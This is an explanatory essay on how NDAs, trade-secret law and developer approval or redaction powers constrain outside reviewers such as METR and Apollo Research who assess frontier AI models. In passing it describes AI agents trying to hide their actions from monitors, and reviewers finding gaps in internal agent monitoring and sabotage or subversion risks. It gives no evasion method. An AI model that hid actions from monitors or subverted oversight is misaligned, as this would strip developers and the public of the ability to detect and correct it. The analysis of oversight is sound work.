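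Britain's offence is newer and narrower. When the UK government proposed it, no existing offence dealt specifically with foreign states acquiring trade secrets. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation (2025) describes it as one of several "genuinely novel" offences. The UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023* (2023) covers even information that the owner failed to protect, if a business could reasonably be expected to protect it. But a reviewer who passes a secret to a commercial rival, with no foreign state involved, does not commit this offence.

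### How an NDA reaches further

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they may come from different agreements, since some refer to the reviewer as a "Supplier" while another refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". Any particular reviewer may therefore not have signed all of these terms.

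The supplier excerpts define confidential information far more broadly than the law defines a trade secret. Their definition covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the supplier learns while doing the work, whether or not it has economic value. It excludes information that is already public, or that the supplier already had or rightfully received from someone else.

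The definition also includes the supplier's "Work Product". The excerpts do not define this term, but it presumably covers whatever the reviewer produces under the contract, including test results, analysis and opinions. Her judgment that a safeguard is inadequate could then be OpenAI's confidential information, even though it did not come from OpenAI and OpenAI may disagree with it.

Even the terms of the agreement are confidential, so a reviewer who publishes a favourable report needs permission to explain what power the company had over the text. OpenAI eased this problem by releasing the excerpts, which a reviewer could not have done on her own.

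The supplier may use her work product for research, academic publication or education if the use is noncommercial and reveals no confidential information without advance written permission. She must also submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted clause does not limit the review to those purposes or set a deadline for a response. On paper, OpenAI has more control over a supplier's text than the CIA had over Victor Marchetti's, because the CIA had only 30 days to respond and could block only classified information.

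A contract offers weaker enforcement than trade-secret law. If a reviewer reveals something that is confidential but not a trade secret, the developer can sue for breach of contract but cannot claim exemplary damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and prosecutors cannot charge the reviewer with a trade-secret offence.

### Tracing a danger finding through the clauses

Suppose a reviewer tests an early version of a model in January, under terms like OpenAI's. The developer has removed the safeguards so that she can measure what the model can do. She concludes that it could help a novice produce a biological weapon, which would put it past the danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy. The developer disputes her method and will not publish the finding or approve her report.

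She cannot publish before the model's release under either kind of contract. The supplier excerpts treat the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with any work product she creates by using them. She could not publish even her conclusion without the numbers, because the conclusion is also work product. The researcher excerpt requires written approval for results from an unreleased version. If the finding is a trade secret, she could also face a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

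The researcher excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The researcher would have to make reasonable efforts to limit what she revealed, seek confidential treatment and let the developer take part in the proceedings. A court might receive the finding under seal without the public learning of it. A legislator's request for the report would not permit disclosure unless the legislator had the legal power to compel an answer.

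In April the developer releases the model. Under the supplier excerpts, a model is non-public if the general public does not have it on the reviewer's proposed publication date, so a release can take earlier results out of this part of the definition. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot. The reviewer tested an early snapshot without safeguards, and the public has a later one with them, so her results are still confidential. This is probably common, because OpenAI describes giving outside testers early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards.

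If she had tested exactly the version that the developer released, her freedom to publish would depend on which contract she had signed. The researcher excerpt would allow her to disclose the results in a noncommercial publication without approval. The supplier excerpts would still require written approval and treat all work product as confidential.

She could rerun the test on the public model. The researcher excerpt would let her publish the new results, but the safeguards might stop the model from answering. Her report would then show that the safeguards worked on her questions, but little about what the model could do if someone got round them. Another organisation that had signed nothing could run the same test, but it would face the same obstacle, and she could not tell it what to look for.

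For most information, the researcher excerpt ends the duty of secrecy two years after each disclosure. It is unclear how this applies to the finding, since the researcher worked it out herself and the developer never disclosed it to her.

The two-year limit also does not apply to trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. After two years the developer has probably replaced the model, and rivals could learn little from what the old one could do. An explanation of how it acquired the ability might still be valuable if the developer trains its newer models the same way. The reviewer has to judge for herself whether the information is still a trade secret, and if she is wrong, she may find out only when the developer sues. Under the supplier excerpts, her duty of confidentiality may never expire, because the published text contains no time limit.

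The finding would have helped customers and governments most in April, when they were deciding how to respond to the release, so a right to publish it two years after the test is much less useful.

### When courts will stop publication

A developer that learns of a planned publication can ask a court to forbid it. American courts are very reluctant to ban speech in advance (known as prior restraint), but they are more willing to act against someone who has promised to keep quiet.

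The leading case on broken promises of confidentiality arose from the 1982 election for governor of Minnesota. Dan Cohen, who was working for one campaign, gave reporters from two newspapers old court records about the opposing candidate for lieutenant governor. The reporters promised not to name him, but their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation, but the state's highest court overturned the award.

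In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the First Amendment did not bar Cohen's claim. The majority reasoned that Minnesota's law on promises applied to everyone, not just the press. It also reasoned that the newspapers had chosen what to promise, so any restriction on publishing the truth was "self-imposed". Justice Blackmun, dissenting, objected to penalising truthful reporting about a political campaign.

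The same reasoning would apply to a reviewer who signed an NDA. However, Cohen sought damages after publication, and a court order that stops a report before anyone can read it is a more serious step. Although the Supreme Court ordered advance review in Frank Snepp's case, it relied heavily on the needs of intelligence work, so a developer protecting its market position has a weaker argument.

Someone who never signed a confidentiality agreement is in a much better position. Robert Lane, a student who ran a website about Ford cars, published internal company documents that anonymous sources had left at his house or in his truck. When Ford told him it would sue, he posted about forty more. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that he had probably broken the state's trade-secret law, but it refused to stop him from publishing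 the documents.

The judge followed an earlier appeals court ruling that had allowed *Business Week* to publish sealed documents from a lawsuit between Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust. Under that ruling, a court may forbid publication only to protect an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment, and a company's commercial interest does not qualify. But the judge noted that Lane had no confidentiality agreement with Ford and owed it no fiduciary duty (a special duty of loyalty). A developer suing a reviewer who had signed an NDA could cite that passage.

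Courts have sometimes ruled against people who signed nothing. Andrew Bunner posted a program online that could decrypt DVDs, and the DVD industry's licensing body claimed that the program contained trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court assumed that he had broken trade-secret law and held that an injunction against him did not violate his right to free speech. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003), the court saw the secrets as purely private information without enough public importance to change the result.

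Justice Moreno (2003), who agreed with the result, described the holding as narrow, meaning only that the First Amendment does not rule out such injunctions in every case. The case then returned to the California Court of Appeal to decide whether the evidence justified the injunction. In 2004 that court ruled that it did not, because the licensing body had not shown that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it.

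The public importance of the information probably matters a great deal. A finding that a model can help people make weapons is of much wider concern than the code that protects DVDs. A journalist who obtained the finding from a reviewer would therefore have a good chance of being allowed to publish it, even in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Her case would be weaker if she also wanted to print the instructions the model gave. The reviewer would still have broken a promise of confidentiality and could owe damages.

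A temporary order can do a lot of damage even if the developer loses the case. On 25 August 1999, the court in Michigan barred Lane from disclosing Ford's documents, and it did not rule in his favour until 7 September. A delay of thirteen days might be enough to get a developer through a product launch without bad news.

### Public-policy limits on NDAs

Under general American contract law, a judge can refuse to enforce a promise of confidentiality if a statute forbids it, or if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The case for refusing is clearer when the promise conceals a crime than when it conceals a dangerous but lawful product. In the latter case, a reviewer cannot know in advance how a judge will weigh the competing interests.

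Courts have been cautious about protecting even disclosures to the government. Mary Cafasso, who had worked for a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, copied almost eleven gigabytes of its files to support a claim that it had defrauded the government. She argued that public policy excused her breach of her confidentiality agreement. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in such an exception but did not adopt one, and ruled that she had taken far too much to qualify in any case. A reviewer who disclosed a single finding would have a better argument than Cafasso about the amount taken, but if she gave the finding to a newspaper, she would need a broader exception than the one the court left open.

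Congress has overridden NDAs on particular subjects. The Speak Out Act of 2022, for example, prevents companies from enforcing NDAs signed before a dispute against people who speak about sexual harassment or assault. It does not cover the dangers of AI models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, but not publication.

English judges have gone further. In the 1980s two former employees of Lion Laboratories gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of the company's breathalyser, which the police were using to test drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because the risk of convicting innocent drivers was serious enough, even though the employees had broken their duty of confidence and the company had done nothing unlawful. This is probably the closest precedent for disclosing a finding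 that an AI system is dangerous, because the case depended on whether a product worked as the public needed it to. A court might still give more weight to a detailed NDA that a reviewer had negotiated with legal advice.

European Union law has the most explicit exceptions. Under Article 5 of the directive, courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to exercise her right to freedom of expression, or if she revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A model can pass a danger threshold without anyone having done wrong, so the reviewer in the example might have to rely on freedom of expression. She would have a stronger case under the misconduct exception if the developer had publicly promised not to release a model past that threshold and then released it.

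The exceptions in Article 5 apply only to the remedies in the directive. A developer might still sue a reviewer for breach of contract over information that was confidential but not a trade secret, and Article 5 might not help her if the contract was under Californian law. She could therefore have a better defence for revealing a trade secret than for revealing her own opinion of the model.

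## Who can approve or cut what an AI reviewer publishes

The terms of a contract like OpenAI's let a developer block almost anything a reviewer wants to publish. METR's reports since 2023 are the best record of how developers have used such powers, because METR has worked with several developers and usually discloses the terms it accepted. Those terms have loosened over that period, but a developer can still remove a great deal.

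### Four powers over a draft

Suppose a reviewer stages 100 attempts by an AI agent to hide what it is doing, and the developer's monitoring system misses 30 of them. In her draft, she reports the numbers, describes the tricks that worked and concludes that the monitoring system is inadequate. A contract may give the developer one or more powers over the draft, and what readers learn depends on those powers.

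| Power | What the developer may do | What happens to the bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Refuse to let the report appear, or set conditions | It may never come out, or it comes out in softer words |
| Redaction right | Remove non-public information | Readers may get the verdict without the numbers or the tricks |
| Notice period | Read the draft before publication | It comes out whole but later, and the developer has an answer ready |
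| Accuracy check | Point out errors for the reviewer to consider | It changes only if the reviewer accepts the correction |

A developer's right to approve a report can change it even if the developer never refuses anything. A reviewer who knows the developer could refuse may replace "inadequate" with "has room for improvement" before she sends the draft, and nobody outside will see the difference. A right to redact puts less pressure on her, because the report will come out in some form. How much less depends on what the developer may remove. If her conclusion counts as non-public information, the developer can cut it and leave a report that describes a test without giving the result.

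With a notice period and an accuracy check, the reviewer still makes the final decision on what to publish. The developer might use the notice period to repair the monitor, which would be good, or to ask a court to stop publication. The accuracy check helps readers if it reveals, say, that ten of the 30 misses happened while the monitor was switched off. But calling a monitor "inadequate" is a judgement, and the developer can dispute it while claiming to correct a fact. A reviewer who needs access again next year may give in.

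### The 2023 pilots

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its first tests for developers, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, were under NDA. A year later, METR explained in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* (2024) that it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and that the results were not formally expected to influence whether the companies released the models.

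The team also saw too little to reach a firm conclusion. According to GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's testing, ARC Evals had several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further to bring out particular abilities). It never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so a reassuring result applied to a weaker model than the one the public got. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests on the final model and fine-tuning by ARC.

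Some of the work reached the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, with the entry for GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. ARC Evals had no right to disclose findings, so the companies presumably agreed to the disclosure.

METR wrote its clarification because some people had taken it for an auditor. It described the pilots as informal and said nobody should think it had audited either model. The confusion is understandable, since a reader who sees an outside organisation's name in a system card will probably assume the organisation could have objected in public.

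### OpenAI's approval of METR's drafts

By August 2025 METR was publishing its own detailed reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI reviewed the drafts first. METR's report on GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and METR told readers that the review had not affected its conclusions or tone. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later wrote on the forum LessWrong that before publication METR had removed details and specific language from an "assurance checklist" (assurances about the model that METR had asked OpenAI for), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

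Sato thought the review process was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That seems fair, but the cuts removed material that would have helped readers check METR's conclusions. The exact wording of an assurance matters because "the model does not hide its abilities" is a much stronger claim than "we have seen no sign that the model hides its abilities". Long extracts of reasoning would have let other researchers judge for themselves what the model was doing.

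OpenAI's influence is easier to trace in *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review*, which METR published in October 2025 under an NDA that required OpenAI's approval. The model gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further, including on harmful material. Before releasing it, OpenAI tried such malicious fine-tuning itself to see whether an attacker could push the model past the "High" danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The experiments covered biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

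METR reviewed the method of these experiments. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an earlier model that had been given the same kind of fine-tuning. METR and other outside reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

OpenAI also decided what the reviewers should comment on. It wanted recommendations about catastrophic risk that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests, and that could be carried out in 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited proposals for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. A developer that limits a review's scope this narrowly has less need to cut material from the published review, and a redaction statement will not include topics the reviewers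 never examined.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table shows eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for other information. The table shows that OpenAI did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed. The discrepancy may come from a high-urgency recommendation that METR counted as only partially addressed.

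That recommendation asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" that included test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

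METR made one material edit after OpenAI's review, and it concerned this same recommendation. METR's draft mentioned differences between the published research paper and the earlier version METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied, told readers what it had removed and why, and said its conclusions had not changed.

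The cut was small, and METR was unusually open about it, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully carried out. Readers can see that OpenAI had not published its criteria, but not how its account of them changed between the draft and the final paper. OpenAI cited a general rule about drafts as its reason for the cut. METR did not report any claim by OpenAI that publishing the comparison would have helped a rival or an attacker.

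### Reading behind Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the same month. It wrote a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work, and gave METR the unredacted text. METR then published a review of the argument and the redactions. METR's *Updates* page lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between 28 October 2025 and 20 October 2026. The first covers this pilot.

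METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk. The public version contained almost all of the evidence, but METR learned some facts privately, including how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) had grown from one model to the next. Anthropic's case relied partly on its new models being similar to older ones that had caused no disaster. A very large jump in effective compute would have weakened that case, so it helped that someone outside the company had seen the figure.

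METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it said its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

A reviewer who has read the redacted text can tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did in March 2026 when it questioned two of the labels in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers got no such assessment with the gpt-oss summary, which OpenAI approved, because METR could only report that OpenAI had asked for a cut. A reviewer's opinion of the redactions is worth less if the developer can block that opinion too. Anthropic still had this power in October 2026, when Jurkovic and colleagues needed its approval to publish their review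 of its misalignment report.

Anthropic did not use it. The reviewers made minor wording changes in response to the company's comments, improved one point of method and kept all their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called the result "relatively lightweight". They had started before the company announced wider access for evaluators on 15 October, and expected different terms in future.

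METR says that the developer's review did not change METR's conclusions in any of these cases. This is decent evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not often use their powers to suppress criticism in published reports. These cases do not show how often a developer refused approval, because a blocked report would not be on METR's list.

### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 dropped the approval right. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act without the companies' knowledge or permission. METR looked at each company over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of testing a single model before release.

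Each company gave METR access to its internal models and a wide range of non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, explicitly as a notice and not as a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information from the companies.

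Until a company approved the release of any non-public information, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. By METR's account, a company could therefore read its private report, dislike the findings, and withdraw. This option makes the lack of an approval right less important. The public report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and then withdrew.

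METR's staff could not easily hint that a company had left, either. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an internal rule that any comment on a developer must rest only on public information. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does not have access to something, since listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to. An employee who knew that a company had left should therefore not criticise it for leaving or answer questions about who had taken part.

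Allowing silent exits made some sense in a pilot. METR was asking four competitors to try a process with no established template, and some might have refused to begin if leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt. METR acknowledged that it offered the option partly because it needs good working relationships with companies. But a company with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to leave silently.

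Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without mention. The report's redaction statement therefore meant only that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

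METR also sometimes chose not to make an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It still stood by its claims and conclusions.

Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is good editing, and it would be odd to criticise METR for that alone. But a reviewer might demand more proof for a criticism than for a compliment, and it is unclear from METR's account whether it did so. Avoiding comparisons between the companies probably harmed the public more than leaving out indefensible claims. A government or a large customer would want to know if one of the four companies monitored its agents much less carefully than the others, and it could not have learned this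 from a rival company's own report.

A redaction statement does not reveal this kind of restraint, because the developer has not removed anything, so the reviewer has to disclose it voluntarily. METR deserves some credit for doing so, and it has also published unflattering findings. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents during a three-week exercise. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

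### The October 2026 principles

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. Under its transparency principles, METR may disclose whether a developer has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed. METR had already made such disclosures in the pilot. The newer statements describe making them as a right that METR holds in the engagement, alongside the developer's right to redact.

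Alongside the principles, METR proposes questions for developers and reviewers to investigate together. It wants the public to have evidence on whether training may hide signs of worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. METR offers to work with developers to produce and share this evidence. This would give the reviewer more say over the questions than METR had in the gpt-oss review, where OpenAI set the scope.

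Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company kept the authority to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". METR describes this power more broadly, saying that it covered any non-public information in METR's November reviews.

Under these terms, the developer whose monitor missed 30 of 100 attempts could not stop METR from publishing a report. It could remove the number and the tricks, but METR could tell readers that its finding depended on evidence they were not allowed to see. That would be awkward for the developer, perhaps enough to make it release the number. But that statement alone would not let readers judge whether "inadequate" was the right word.

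The following month, Apollo Research negotiated slightly different terms with OpenAI for a four-month assessment by a team of six. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

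The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable resembles the American rule against classifying information to prevent embarrassment. It has the same weakness, because a finding that makes OpenAI look bad will usually also contain something confidential, which can be given as the reason for redacting it. The ban is still better than none, because it gives Apollo grounds to object.

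Apollo also accepted a restriction that does not appear in METR's public statements. It cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

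The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's guess reported as fact, but it also gives the company something close to a right to approve any fact that exists only in people's memories.

### Redaction statements and the ISC's legal duty

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must tell readers when the Prime Minister has excluded something from a report, and neither he nor an intelligence agency can negotiate the removal of that statement. METR's redaction statements depend on what developers agree to. If a developer insisted on hiding the existence of redactions, METR would have to refuse the work or accept a report that looked complete.

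The ISC's duty also applies to every exclusion, however trivial, whereas METR in its pilot mentioned only those it thought important. Readers of the pilot report therefore could not tell how much had been left out, while ISC reports at least mark exclusions with asterisks.

The *Justice and Security Act 2013* does not require the ISC to say whether its conclusions depended on what is missing, but METR's statement does address this. That is probably the more useful information for someone deciding how far to trust a conclusion. Parliament could adopt the idea for the ISC without revealing any secrets, though agencies might object that it would help a hostile state guess which gaps were worth investigating.

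METR's statements still need careful reading, because similar-looking notices can mean very different things. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had made no redactions. The pilot's statement ruled out only redactions that were both important and unmentioned. In November, METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Company auditors deal with a similar problem by using standard phrases, so investors know what a "qualified" opinion means. METR has begun to speak of "qualified" redaction statements, but other reviewers have not agreed on what would trigger one.

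Neither the statement nor the statutory duty helps if the report is not published. A developer with an approval right can prevent the statement by blocking the review, and a company that used METR's silent exit left no report in which a statement could appear. The Prime Minister cannot block an ISC report as quietly, because the Committee's members sit in Parliament and can complain there about the delay.

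### Evidence or only verdicts

Readers have to trust a reviewer a lot if the reviewer can publish a verdict but not the reasons for it. Cotra argues that reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, which she calls evidence transparency. She worked on METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so she has dealt with redactions herself.

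Cotra first argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too general for anyone to prove or disprove, and that no developer has made public claims that cover all the important questions. She would prefer reviewers to work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence that bears on them. She accepts that readers will have to trust reviewers not to lie, but she does not think they should also have to trust reviewers' judgement on hard scientific questions.

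Cotra expects developers themselves to benefit. Safety researchers learn what other companies are doing mainly from what those companies publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Existing reports often leave out the practical details a rival would need to copy a good monitoring or training method. Companies could in theory exchange these details privately, but she says people have tried this and found it very hard.

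Publication would also let scientists outside AI companies take a greater part in debates about safety standards. They currently know too little to contribute much. A catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, but they would gain much less than a developer's employees from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.

Cotra's remaining argument is that published evidence and methods let other researchers spot a careless or overly friendly reviewer, and make it harder for a developer to hire one for being careless or friendly. If METR spent a month inside a company and published only one sentence about risk, nobody could tell whether it had investigated well.

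Developers accept part of this case. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but it withholds information that could help attackers or competitors. Instead of publishing everything, it gives a few outsiders deep access.

The two positions conflict most over what rivals should learn. Cotra wants reports detailed enough for one developer to copy another's safety practices, while Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A report can satisfy both aims when it describes a monitoring method that reveals little about how to build a stronger model, but not when it covers how much AI is accelerating a company's research, because the best evidence on that risk is also what a competitor would most like to know.

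Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a different approach, in which reviewers try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo is testing four claims in its assessment of OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is specific enough to be disproved, which partly answers Cotra's complaint about vagueness. Other claims, such as that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion, depend more on judgement, and readers would still need to see the evidence to assess them.

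Cotra does not expect reviewers to publish everything, because they have limited time and developers will keep redacting intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

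## The redacted assessment of Anthropic and Parliament's request for the full report

In the autumn of 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that improvement came from AI doing the company's research. If AI models help to build better models, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check whether it is safe. METR published its conclusions on 5 November without most of the supporting evidence, and within a month a House of Commons committee had asked for the rest.

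### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Brinsa adds that they saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to each model. Outsiders usually know only the launch date, but a model may have been helping with research inside the company long before that.

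Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and what employees said.

The assessment came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest stock market debut ever, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A finding of rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm legislators.

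### The estimate and its uncertainty

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
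|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The benchmark analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A rate of 1.9 means the company made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can lower the estimate to almost no acceleration, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

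METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated what they could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

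METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, which seems right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

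If the pace became "twice as fast" and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8 rather than 2.

### What readers did not get

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

METR responded with a table listing the evidence that was important to its conclusions and whether it could discuss each item. It said that the table and the descriptions elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that was important to those conclusions. But it also said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, so some descriptions of the missing evidence may be vague.

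The loss is greater because the hidden evidence was more than a few plain figures. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, and METR's team was not unanimous. Another group with the same files might reasonably have arrived at 1.5. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Someone who does not trust METR's judgement must rely mainly on the benchmark analysis, whose range starts at 1.1. That is weak support for a claim that could justify new laws. METR settled on about two partly because of the undisclosed evidence, so the redactions affect the main number as well as the supporting detail.

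Most METR staff, like the public, have access only to the redacted report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote about the assessment the day after it came out and said she had not seen the unredacted version.

### The factor of two in August

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August 2026 risk report, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

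The private version, which METR read, expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

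The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has attached consequences to the number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if overall progress is running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore sounds as if the company has not reached its own threshold.

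METR assessed that claim in its companion review of the risk report's section on automated research, also published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence in August was not false, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the company's doubt about that estimate. It is hard to see how a competitor could have used that doubt, since knowing that Anthropic's factor might be 2.1 instead of 1.9 does not help a rival build anything. The doubt was probably the most useful part of the passage for a regulator or a customer, because it meant that the company might have reached its own warning line. The indicators behind the estimate may have been sensitive, but Anthropic could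 have hidden those and kept the caveat.

Checking redactions one at a time can miss this kind of problem, because each cut may have a respectable reason while the remaining text sounds more confident than the original. Reviewers would do better to also ask whether someone who read only the public version would believe the same thing as someone who read the private one. METR's review did roughly that, and Anthropic did not redact the comparison, although it had the right to. But readers did not learn of the company's doubt until about twelve weeks after the risk report.

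In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found the evidence inadequate for the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests. Readers of that review could follow each criticism and judge whether it was fair. By November, METR knew far more about Anthropic's research, but its readers could check less of the reasoning.

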